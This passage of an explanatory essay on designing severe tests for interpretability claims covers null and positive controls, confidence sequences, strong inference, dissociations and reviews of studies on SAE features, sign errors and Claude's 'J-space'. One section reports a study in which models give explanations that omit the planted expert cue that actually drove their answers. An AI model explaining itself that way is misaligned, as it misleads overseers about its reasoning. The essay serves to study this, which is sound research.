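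The ablation supported the label if S exceeded 1.96 and predictions of the labelled word became worse. As controls, the researchers matched each feature with up to three others from the same layer that had different labels but were active about as often and as strongly. They tested these controls on the original feature's word. They excluded features whose word was too rare in the test texts and a few that had no suitable match, which left 405.

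The positive controls were directions in which small changes to the state most affected the labelled word's score. Removing such a direction should harm predictions of that word in particular.

| Model and layer | Labels supported | Matched controls that passed | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the reverse effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| 160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
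| 410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| 410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |

Ablation supported 45% of the labels, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The 0.5% figure makes the test look slightly more severe than it is, because the researchers used a majority rule for the three controls. Using only the first control for each feature, the rate was 2%, which gives a severity of about 0.98 against the rival explanation that removing any equally active feature would have the same effect. If there were no true effect, a score would exceed 1.96 about 2.5% of the time, so the matched controls passed about as often as expected by chance.

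The ablation may have missed some genuine effects, so the other 55% of labels aren't necessarily wrong. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the labels. If it were equally sensitive to real features and had no false passes, about 44% of the features (0.40/0.90) would have the predicted effect, and missed effects would explain little of the shortfall. But the positive controls were probably easier to detect than real features, because the researchers chose them for their influence on the labelled word. The researchers also used the same score to decide where the positive controls were valid, so the 90% is less independent than it seems.

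In Pythia-410M, many positive controls had the opposite of the intended effect. They were not reliable examples of the claimed property, so their low detection rates neither show that the test is insensitive nor validate it. It is therefore unclear how many of this model's unsupported labels are wrong and how many are correct but missed by the test.

The researchers also added each feature where it was normally inactive. This supported 65% of the labels, including 100 of the 222 that the ablation had not supported. They ran no matched controls for this intervention, so its severity is unknown and the 65% is hard to compare with the 45%.

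The 95% confidence interval for the 45% runs from 29% to 58%, whereas 405 independent features would give roughly 40% to 50%. The interval is wider because many features share a label, and features with the same label tend to pass or fail together. The researchers also revised the labels, the ablation and the controls after seeing an initial result of 46% for features and 7% for controls. The gap between features and controls was therefore already large before the revisions, but the revisions may have contributed to the very low rate for controls.

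### What a few controls can show

None of the 16 nulls passed the first test, but this doesn't mean its false-pass rate is zero. If each null independently had a probability f of passing, the chance that none of n nulls would pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 16 nulls, this gives 1 − 0.829, or about 17%. The researcher can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the severity is at least 0.83, but not that it is at least 0.95.

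| Nulls tested, none passing | Upper bound on false-pass rate | Lower bound on severity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 0.47 |
| 16 | 17% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.86 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.99 |

The same calculation applies to positive controls. The intervention test for maps between models accepted all four genuine maps, but a test with 47% sensitivity would also accept all four one time in twenty.

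The 17% bound is optimistic because the 16 nulls came from only four constructions, each repeated at four layers. If a construction always gave the same result at every layer, the researcher would have only four independent nulls, and the bound would be 53%. In an earlier run that defined labels differently, one noisy copy passed. One pass out of 16 would raise the bound to about 26%, even if all 16 nulls were independent.

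The bound also covers only nulls like those tested. The noisy copies kept almost none of the original features' association with their words and scored at most 1.2, far below the threshold of 4. The original features scored 137 to 187. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concedes that this set of nulls "tests little". A thousand more such nulls would bring the bound below 1% without showing whether the test would reject a more plausible false label. The researchers used these 16 nulls only on the first test, so the results give no information about the severity of the ablation.

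The p-value in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and the 14% in the table measure different things. The p-value compares one network's score with the scores of randomised networks. With 20 randomised networks, it can be as low as 1/21, or 0.048, because a network no different from them would beat all 20 only one time in 21. The 14% applies to a fixed threshold, which one randomised network in ten might exceed even if none of the first 20 did.

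### Confidence intervals for an effect

Controls estimate how often a test passes when it shouldn't. Researchers also need to know how precisely they have measured an effect in the first place. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the result of an intervention experiment as an average over a specified population of inputs and interventions. If each run gives a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, then a simple 95% confidence interval for the average extends

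√(log(2/0.05) / 2n)

on either side of the observed value. With 2,000 runs, this is 0.03.

This interval isn't valid if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when she likes them, which Mayo criticizes as optional stopping. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that have a 95% chance of all containing the true average at every point in the experiment. One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler for each possible value of the average, who bets against that value as the results come in. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their money by 20, so the researcher rules out any value for which this happens.

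Asiaee applied this method to proposed indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small. Asiaee copied each circuit's activations from an ordinary run into a run on an altered prompt, then measured the share of the model's normal preference for the correct name that returned. A 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% on average. After 2,000 runs, the betting interval extended about 0.005 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.07 for a simpler confidence sequence. Asiaee could have stopped after 357 runs and still claimed a recovery above 95%.

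It took 840 runs to establish that a circuit with only three heads also recovered more than 95%. Both measurements are precise, but neither shows which circuit is the better account of the mechanism. Intervals like these address sampling error, but more runs do not rule out rivals that predict the same average. In Makelov and colleagues' three-number network, for example, 1,000 patches along the illusory direction would give a simple interval for recovery of 0.96 to 1, but the test would still have zero severity against the dormant-pathway explanation. Asiaee makes the same distinction, saying that the method solves the problem of estimation but not of identification.

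The result also depends on the choice of interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee compared an image classifier with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks gave the same answer 99.0% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. These figures are averages over different sets of interventions, so a confidence interval is hard to interpret unless the researcher says how she chose the interventions.

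The same methods can put an interval around severity, since a false-pass rate is an average of zeros and ones. The researcher would have to specify a population of null controls and sample from it at random. Most published tests instead use a few null controls that the researchers devised themselves.

### Do error rates carry over to larger models?

Vilas and colleagues observe that most researchers assume "without guarantees" that methods developed on small networks will eventually work on large ones. Extrapolating error rates from small networks to large ones is no safer. Earlier work found that automatic labelling scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues found that random networks also scored lower than trained ones in small Pythia models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A severity estimate from the small models would therefore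 have been too high for the large ones.

Sensitivity can also change, in either direction. For example, ablating name-retrieving heads in Pythia was a far more sensitive test in the largest model than in the smallest. For SAE features, the positive controls that worked in Pythia-160M often failed in Pythia-410M, which is less than three times as large. Even within the same model, the test detected 79% of the positive controls at one layer and 100% at another.

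Trying a test on a small network is usually more informative when the test fails than when it works. If the test accepts a false mechanism in a network simple enough to check by hand, then passing the test cannot by itself rule out the same kind of mistake in other networks. How often the mistake occurs in a large model depends on how common the rival mechanism is there and how the test responds to it. If the test works on the small network, that may only be because the network lacked the backup heads, dormant pathways or overlapping concepts that would have caused an error.

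The most relevant error rate comes from controls in the same model, at the same layer, on the same prompts and with edits of the same dose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some null controls require no retraining of the model, such as rotating the states at one layer, randomising a single block or shuffling labels. Positive controls are harder to obtain because researchers rarely know for certain what any part of a large model does. Without positive controls, a researcher can measure how often her test passes false claims of a particular kind, but not how often it misses true ones.

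## How is an experiment designed to tell the rivals apart?

When null controls show that a test often passes even though a rival is true, the researcher needs a different test, one for which the claim and the rival predict different results. In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing faster than other sciences because their researchers looked for such tests systematically. His method has three steps:

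1. Think of several hypotheses that could each be true.
2. Devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them.
3. Carry it out in a way that gives a clear result.

The researcher then divides the remaining hypotheses into narrower ones and starts again. Platt compares this to climbing a tree, with the result at each fork deciding which branch to take. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA has two strands. These might stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled DNA with isotopes of different density, in an experiment where either result would have excluded a serious possibility. They found that the strands separate.

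Platt's advice to start with several hypotheses came from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who thought that people with only one hypothesis grow fond of it and force the facts to fit it. Platt also recommended asking of any experiment the question that gives Idiolect's *But sir, what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?* (2016) its title. The original verb flip disproves only the hypothesis that the edit makes no difference.

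*Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* describes how Platt's article influenced fields from ecology to psychology, and how it was severely criticised for idealising certain sciences and for weaknesses in its history and philosophy. Most experiments on neural networks also can't exclude a hypothesis outright, as Platt wanted. As Duhem argued, a prediction may fail because of a faulty assumption, so an edit may fail to flip the verb even if the claim being tested is true. A researcher can still use Platt's method by asking how probable each result would be under each hypothesis.

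### From rivals to tests

For an intervention experiment, the procedure has five steps:

1. State the claim precisely, including which part of the model it concerns, what property that part carries and how the model uses it.
2. List the rivals that have some support of their own.
3. Write down what the claim and each rival predict for every practical intervention.
4. Choose the interventions on which these predictions differ most.
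5. Before collecting data, fix the prompts, the edits, the measure and the result that would count as failure.

In the running example, the claim and its three rivals (any disturbance, a dormant pathway and the nearest noun) all predicted the original flip, so the researcher adds three tests.

In Test B, she varies the source. She patches the coordinate into "The key" from plural sources such as "The lamps" and singular ones such as "The lamp", then does the same with "The keys" as the base. The test passes if the verb flips only when source and base differ in number. However, a singular source has almost the same coordinate as "The key", so patching from it would barely change the state, and the verb would stay the same even if any large disturbance could flip it. To avoid this, whenever source and base have the same number, she adds a change at right angles to the direction so that all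 the edits are the same size.

Test C removes the part of the direction that has no effect on downstream computation, then repeats the flip. Makelov and colleagues used this check in GPT-2.

Test D uses two nouns that differ in number. The base is "The key next to the cabinets" and the source is "The keys next to the cabinet". The patch should push the model towards "are" if the direction carries the subject's number, and towards "is" if it carries the nearest noun's.

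For each test, she might require the predicted verb on at least 80 of 100 new prompts in each direction, and write down this threshold before running any tests. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) is an example from outside interpretability that studies how networks of language models share information. Before one experiment, its researchers wrote a table of what three hypotheses predicted and recorded the file's timestamp and hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. They point out that these records are local and not in a third-party registry, so readers still have to trust the researchers about the date.

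The probabilities of passing in this table are again invented.

| Test | Claim | Any disturbance | Dormant pathway | Nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flip | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: only sources of opposite number flip the verb | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| C: the edit works without the part nothing downstream reads | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| D: the verb follows the subject when the nearest noun disagrees | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
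| B, C and D all pass, if they err independently | 0.65 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Each new test is severe against one rival and much less severe against at least one other. Test B would nearly always expose a mere disturbance, but a dormant pathway that responds to number would usually pass it. Every rival has only a small chance of passing all three tests. If the researcher first gave each account a probability of 25%, passing all three would raise the claim's probability to 86%, whereas the original flip raised it to only 27%.

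A failed test is informative too. If B passed and C failed, the probability of the dormant-pathway account would rise to about 71% and that of the claim would fall to about 12%. Platt's next step would be to divide the dormant-pathway account into narrower hypotheses, such as ones about which unit the edit switches on.

### Why independence is the weak point

The table's last row multiplies the three probabilities, which is correct only if, under each account, passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the others. Suppose one dormant pathway in twenty has no disconnected part, so test C can't detect it. If these pathways also always passed B and D, the chance of a dormant pathway passing all three would be 0.05 instead of 0.03. The error could be larger for the disturbance account. If the 5% of disturbances that pass B also passed C and D, the chance of a disturbance passing all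 three would be 0.05, about eight times the figure in the table.

However the three tests depend on one another, a rival's chance of passing all of them can't exceed its chance of passing the hardest one. If the individual figures are right, the severity of the whole set is therefore at least 0.95 against the disturbance and the dormant pathway, and at least 0.90 against the nearest noun. A set without any severe test has no such guarantee. If a rival had a 0.5 chance of passing each of ten tests, its chance of passing them all would be about 0.001 if the tests were independent, but 0.5 if it always passed or failed them together.

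Tests often give wrong results together because they share materials. If every plural subject in the prompts ends in "s", a direction that registers only the subject's last letter could pass B, C and D almost every time. The researcher didn't list this rival in the table, but she could test it with "children" and "mice", which are plural without a final "s", and "bus", which is singular with one. Using a different layer or a newly trained model would make the tests less dependent on each other, but neither would expose the spelling rival if the prompts stayed the same.

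Extra tests also raise the chance of rejecting a true claim. With the figures in the table, a true claim would fail at least one of the three tests 35% of the time. If she ran ten independent tests, and a true claim had an 85% chance of passing each one, it would fail at least one of them 80% of the time. She should therefore decide beforehand whether a single failure refutes the claim or only calls for further investigation.

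### Contrasting sources

Test B uses contrasting sources, which work best when each account predicts a different output. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two to get an intermediate value, S1, and then adds the third. For the base input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the output is 9. For the source input [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9. If the researcher copies the state said to hold S1 from the source run into the base run, the hypothesis predicts an output of 9 + 5, or 14.

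Suppose instead that this state holds only the first number, while the network gets the second from elsewhere. The patched output would then be 4 + 3 + 5, or 12. If the state already held the sum of all three numbers, the output would be 15. An experimenter who recorded only that the output had changed would miss these differences.

A source can also test whether the output stays the same when it should. The source [3, 1, 6] has the same S1 as the base, 4, so the hypothesis predicts that the output will stay at 9. The output would be 11 if the state held only the first number and 10 if the state held the full sum. General disturbance is also unlikely to leave the output at exactly 9.

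### Dissociation

Neuropsychologists look for a dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability and spares another. This is weak evidence that the part is specific to the impaired ability, because that ability may be easier to disrupt. In a double dissociation, damage to a different part also impairs the second ability and spares the first, which can't be explained by one ability being easier to disrupt. In the running example, editing the number direction should change "is" to "are" but not to "was", and editing a tense direction should change "is" to "was" but not to "are".

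*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar, 2026) uses a related design to study a common mistake in mathematics, where a language model writes a single wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the calculation correctly. The researchers collected such errors, along with correct answers, from five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they identified late layers that pushed the model towards the sign it wrote, and found a direction associated with minus signs. They then replayed each solution up to the sign and subtracted this direction.

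If the direction carries "minus", subtracting it should change minus signs, whether they are correct or not, and leave plus signs alone. If it carries the error itself, subtracting it should change wrong signs and leave correct ones alone. The table shows the share of signs that changed at the highest strength in one of the two tasks, calculating determinants.

| What the model had written | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
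|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong minus | 28% | 39% | 35% | 34% |
| correct minus | 42% | 59% | 95% | 63% |
| wrong plus | 0% | 2% | 43% | 55% |
| correct plus | 0% | 10% | 0% | 79% |

The four models look much the same if we compare only the results for wrong minus signs. The other rows show that the direction affects minus signs fairly specifically in Qwen and Gemma, but changes signs of every kind in Mistral. In Llama, it changed none of the 72 correct plus signs but 29 of the 68 wrong ones, which doesn't fit the "minus" interpretation well. In all four models, it changed correct minus signs more often than wrong ones, which counts against the idea that it carries the error.

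A random direction of the same size changed only one of 923 wrong minus signs in the whole experiment. That comparison didn't reveal the problem in Mistral, which appeared only when Agarwal and colleagues included answers that should have stayed the same. The result is still a single dissociation, because they didn't test a direction that changes plus signs and leaves minus signs unchanged.

### Graded doses and both directions

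A researcher can also strengthen the intervention in steps. In the running example, she could move the coordinate from −2 to 3 one unit at a time. If the model uses the direction, each step should make "are" more probable. If the patch works by pushing an inactive unit over its threshold, the first few steps should have no effect. Ahmad and colleagues used this contrast to distinguish dormant backups from components that always oppose an ablated one.

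A steady rise doesn't exclude every dormant pathway. In Makelov and colleagues' three-number network, the output rises in exact proportion to the edit along the illusory direction, so a graded dose is not a severe test against that pathway. Nor is it a severe test against general disturbance, since larger edits usually do more damage. The researcher also has to test comparison directions at the same doses. Agarwal and colleagues did this at three strengths. In four of the five models, the minus direction changed more wrong signs as the strength rose, while the random direction had almost no effect. The fifth model, Phi-4, barely responded at any strength, although the researchers had located its sign-writing layers at least as clearly as in the other models.

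Testing an intervention and its reverse separates accounts that predict the same result for only one of them. For example, if a pathway is dormant, adding a direction may switch a behaviour on even though removing it from ordinary states has no effect. Agarwal and colleagues also copied average activations between runs with errors and runs with correct answers. If a layer carried information about whether the sign was right, copying from correct runs should repair errors and copying from runs with errors should cause them. Copying from correct runs repaired almost nothing, as they had predicted. The reverse copy broke 79 of 107 correct answers in Mistral but none of 130 in Llama. Almost any change to these layers in Mistral may make the sign wrong, so the reverse copy alone would not show that the layer carries the error.

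### New inputs on which the rivals diverge

If two properties always occur together in the inputs, no intervention on those inputs will show which one a component represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical translation model. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't give the doctor's gender, but the Spanish translation has to, and the model writes the masculine "El doctor". A critic suspects that it chose the masculine because the sentence is about a doctor.

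Suppose one neuron causes a model to write "el", and in the model's training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor" or "male". On sentences like those in the training data, it would be active in the same cases under either interpretation, and switching it off would remove "el", so a successful ablation could not distinguish the two. The difference matters because a "doctor" neuron would make the model biased, whereas a "male" neuron might only be expressing a gender stated in the sentence.

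To tell the interpretations apart, the researcher needs sentences that break the usual pairing of profession and gender, such as those in the middle two rows of this table.

| Sentence | "Doctor" neuron | "Male" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor lost his watch | active | active |
| The doctor lost her watch | active | inactive |
| The nurse lost his watch | inactive | active |
| The nurse lost her watch | inactive | inactive |

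The neuron may fit neither column. For example, if it were active in the first three rows, it would respond to either property. The model never saw such combinations in training, so the result also depends on how the model generalises, and another model trained on the same data might behave differently. Lee and colleagues think an interpretation should hold on inputs both inside and outside the training distribution. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-format text, which failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

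Agarwal and colleagues found a similar change between tasks. On wrong answers to determinant problems, one late layer in Gemma pushed towards a minus sign whichever sign the model wrote. On integration by parts, the same layer supported whichever sign the model was already writing. A claim about what this layer does is therefore incomplete unless it names the task.

An interpretation can hold up on new inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* reports that features with a distinctive causal role in a model's behaviour were the most reliable predictors of whether it would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. This suggests that intervention tests can identify features that remain relevant on such inputs, although a feature can predict whether answers are correct even if its label is wrong.

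### Does an explanation reuse the cause of the answer?

*What Would Falsify It?*, a September 2026 preprint by Arshia Eftekharizadeh, combines several of these devices. It examines whether a language model that explains its answer uses the information that caused the answer or makes up a plausible reason afterwards. The transcript can't settle this, because a model might use a cause without mentioning it.

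To give models' answers a known cause, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was, for example, (B). The expert's answer was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then gave the models that option as their answer and asked why they had chosen it. Only 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of their explanations credited the expert. In a matching version of each question, the expert named a different wrong option, but the answer to be explained stayed the same.

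Eftekharizadeh tried three kinds of evidence that the explanation uses the cue, each with its own control. The first was that a few components account for most of the cue's effect. In earlier work with a different cue, 24 of 476 components had recovered 91% of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. For the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 on one set of questions but only 1.85 on another, below the required 2. As a stricter check, Eftekharizadeh rescored the earlier result over the whole text instead of at one position, and its ratio fell to 1.28. Since that measure missed an effect already known to exist, a low ratio on it could not have supported the conclusion that the explanation doesn't use the cue.

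The next evidence came from patching activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. The resulting change in next-word probabilities is measured on a scale where the change from swapping the cue itself counts as 1. The patch moved the readout by 0.194, and a patch from a source with the other cue moved it by 0.189. Half the sum, about 0.19, is the effect of any such patch, and half the difference, about 0.0025, is the part that depends on the cue. Without the second patch, the 0.194 would look like a substantial transfer of information.

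The similar sizes revealed that the patch had mistakenly copied states from the words of the cue onto other words in the prompt. Eftekharizadeh replaced the missing cue with a neutral sentence of the same length, and the difference between the two sources was then −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. A sham cue naming an option that didn't exist produced a general effect about ten times as large as the neutral sentence did, but again the effect didn't detectably depend on the cue. All these figures come from 40 questions and one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, so the experiment rules out a large transfer but not one of a few per cent.

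For the last kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh found directions in the models' states that predicted which option the expert had named. These directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation between paired states on new questions. Eftekharizadeh then erased the state's component along such a direction, or replaced it with its value under the other cue, and checked whether the explanation changed. One control used random directions with the same statistical spread as ordinary states. Another used directions fitted by the same procedure after scrambling the labels for which option the expert had named.

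A model met the criterion only if the cue direction had an effect distinguishable from zero and the control direction's effect was both close to zero and clearly less than half as large. Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules in advance and chose each layer by how well it predicted the cue, without looking at the effect of any intervention. The table shows the most informative result for each model, including a fourth that Eftekharizadeh tested later under the same rules.

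| Model | Edit | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | erase | 0.0000 | no detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | replace | 0.0001 | detectable but negligible |
| Llama-3.2-3B | erase | 0.0028 | scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | replace | 0.0005 | met the criterion, but the controls' edits were smaller |

The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, and erasing the cue direction always had a clearly larger effect than erasing the random one. With only the random direction as a control, the result would have looked like evidence that the explanation uses the cue. But the scrambled directions reproduced most of the effect with edits of similar size, so the fitting procedure could account for much of it. This control may be too strict, because scrambled directions can resemble the original, as many did in SteerCheck. Erasing a direction is also the same as erasing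 its opposite, so a scrambled direction close to either one would have a similar effect.

The only pass, in Llama-3.2-1B, is doubtful for a different reason. The directions all had length one, but replacing a coordinate changes the state by the difference in that coordinate between the two runs. The cue direction's edits were about three times as large as the scrambled directions' and twelve times as large as the random directions'. The scrambled directions had 16% to 23% of the cue direction's effect. If effects grew in proportion to edit size, equal edits would raise this to between 40% and 65%, close to or above the limit of one half. Eftekharizadeh kept the pass on record because the rules didn't require edits of equal size, but doesn't treat it as clean evidence of use.

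Results from the same model also show why it helps to hold back data. Erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to select the design, with an interval that excluded zero. On the final test questions, the effect was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

The failures are weak evidence that the explanations ignore the cue. The edits changed the state at only one word, and the expert's sentence was still in the prompt, so the model could use it directly when processing later words. This last test was not tried on a model with a known link between cue and explanation as a positive control, so its sensitivity is unknown. Changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, and the design can't separate their effects. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that these experiments did not establish that the explanations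 use the cue.

### Predict, intervene, validate

A related proposal tests a claim on many models instead of one. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, divides the work into three stages:

- *Predict:* derive a measurable sign of the mechanism, register it, and use it to make blind predictions about new models.
- *Intervene:* edit the mechanism, with controls and graded doses, and report the size of the effect.
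- *Validate:* freeze all settings and check whether the claim still holds in conditions unlike those in which the researcher developed it.

Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The claim concerned dimensions of their internal state that don't vary with the input. In 300 new networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and the method found 92.0% of the true cases. Editing the weights produced the predicted break in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

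Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to reach thresholds set in advance, so the procedure can reject a hypothesis. Estimating its severity from this count would require knowing independently that the rejected hypotheses were false. But a population of networks gives the probabilities in a severity calculation a clear meaning, because the researcher can count how often a prediction fails in new networks.

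The three stages and Eftekharizadeh's controls address different weaknesses. Blind prediction prevents a researcher from adjusting the claim to fit the results, and validation tests how far the claim extends. Neither guarantees that a rival would have predicted a different result. A direction that registers a final "s" could pass all three stages if every network learned from the same kind of sentence. The researcher still has to name that rival and find inputs or edits for which it and the claim predict different results.

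### What the extra tests cost

Training 300 small recurrent networks takes little compute, but nobody can train 300 copies of a frontier model to test one claim about its mechanism. Even experiments on existing models can require a lot of data or compute. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so Agarwal and colleagues had to give Gemma 4,050 determinant problems to collect enough sign errors. Their largest model, with 675 billion parameters, received the least severe tests because interventions would have required too much compute. They only located the layers where its signs emerged.

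Asiaee reports that the betting method for confidence intervals needed 10 to 30 times less sampling to certify a result. Better statistics can therefore reduce the work of measuring an effect, but not of ruling out rival explanations.

Fixing predictions in advance takes little computing, but it can make the published result less tidy. Agarwal and colleagues registered criteria for 29 checks and passed 23. They reported the six misses, including one in which a layer in Qwen did the opposite of what they had predicted. Readers can learn more from this record than from 23 successes chosen afterwards, because the misses show that the checks could fail.

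Some questions can be answered without intervening inside the model. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of unexpected behaviour by editing prompts and seeing what changed. They also gave AI agents tools for reading activations, and these agents predicted the results no better than agents that had read only the transcript. Editing a prompt is a direct and easy way to test which part of it caused a behaviour. It can't show whether a particular direction in the model's activations carried the information, so a claim about that direction still needs the more demanding experiments inside the model.

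In the running example, the three tests take modest but different amounts of work. Test D needs only a few dozen sentences with two nouns, and it is the only test that is severe against the nearest-noun account. Test C requires the researcher to work out which later components read the direction, which is much harder in a large model. Test B needs the most runs because she has to match the dose of every edit. If she wants a tool for changing verbs in short sentences such as "The key is", B may be enough. If she wants to say how the model keeps track of its subjects, she needs D, and she also needs C to find out whether the model uses the direction when nobody edits it.

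## How severe were the tests behind claims about frontier models?

The developers of frontier models also publish interpretations of them, which they test by intervening in one model or a few related ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents several such interpretations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Most of the paper's predictions came true, but some of these successes are far better evidence than others because the controls differ so much between claims.

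Gurnee and colleagues' main claim borrows from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a shared workspace of limited capacity whose contents they can all use. They claim that a small part of Claude's internal state has a similar function, in that the model can report what this part contains and reason with it, while most other processing happens elsewhere. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

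### A direction for every word

To find the proposed workspace, they calculated how a small change to the state at one layer would change the model's final state, which determines the next word. For layer ℓ, they averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where t is the word at which the state changes and t′ is that word or any later one. Combining this matrix with the one that turns final states into word scores gives a direction for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. A state with a high coordinate along the "spider" direction tends to make the model write "spider", either at once or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A state's J-space component is the part that a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, can reproduce. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's states.

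Their usual intervention swaps two coordinates. If a state has 5 along the "spider" direction and 1 along the "ant" direction, the edited state has 1 and 5, and everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. This avoids a problem with some edits to SAE features, which replace the state with the SAE's edited reconstruction and so also discard whatever the SAE failed to capture (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies). Unless the experimenter adds this reconstruction error back, the result mixes its effect with that of the edit.

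### Reporting a concept

The first claim is that a model relies on a concept's J-space component to report that concept. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It named soccer, but when they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, it named rugby. They acknowledge that some effect like this was to be expected, because they had defined the directions by their influence on the model's words. The swap alone is therefore a weak test of this claim.

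In a better test, they represented each concept without using the J-lens. They took the model's state just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space component, which had only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, then made swaps of equal size with each. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space component and in 5% with the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their ordinary values to prevent later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space.

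The remainder contains most of what distinguishes the concept, so it is a much more demanding control than a random direction, and general disturbance is a poor explanation of the 59%. But the split favours the J-space component, because it puts whatever promotes particular words there and leaves the rest in the remainder. This bias is less of a concern because the experimenters calculated the J-lens on general text, not on this task, whereas DAS fits a direction to the result it is meant to explain.

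Another experiment counts against the rival explanation that these directions promote a word regardless of context. The experimenters told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the "lightning" direction while it read this message. The model named lightning when its reply called for the name of the thought, but not earlier. The experimenters also removed the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-space directions from word to word. This reduced the rate at which the model named an implanted concept from 0.54 to 0.09, whereas removing random heads from the same layers didn't reduce it. The random heads were an imperfect control, because removing them changed 2% of next-word predictions in ordinary text, compared with 5% for the relay heads.

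### Steps the model doesn't write down

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions it. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space carries such intermediate steps. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" there, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the predicted new answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If the swap had only damaged the model's processing in a general way, it would hardly ever have produced the right answer for a different animal.

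A more serious rival explanation is that the "ant" direction contains a little of "6", so the swap inserts the answer directly. To test this, the experimenters also swapped the directions for the answers. If the first swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth in the network, but the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier.

They then built a vector for each intermediate concept from prompts that imply the concept in different ways, again without the J-lens, and split each vector as before. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. The table gives the results for 90 prompts.

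| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| the two J-lens directions | 60% |
| the J-space component of the independent vector | 61% |
| the remainder | 28% |
| the remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

These figures bear on the dormant-pathway rival, which holds that the model ordinarily carries "spider" in the remainder and that editing the J-space component opens a route it doesn't normally use. If so, swapping the remainder while holding the J-space fixed should have changed the answer, but it seldom did. The rival also implies that the model doesn't need the J-space in ordinary runs. But accuracy on the two-step questions fell when the experimenters removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each word, and it came close to zero when they removed them across the widest range of layers. The removal changed most next-word predictions in ordinary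 text much less.

Together these tests are fairly severe, because they include additions and removals, a control from the same concept, and a prediction about depth. They don't rule out a second copy of the concept in a form that the averaged vector missed. The model might also need both parts of the vector to agree, in which case swapping only the remainder would fail even though the model uses the remainder.

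### Flexible and automatic tasks

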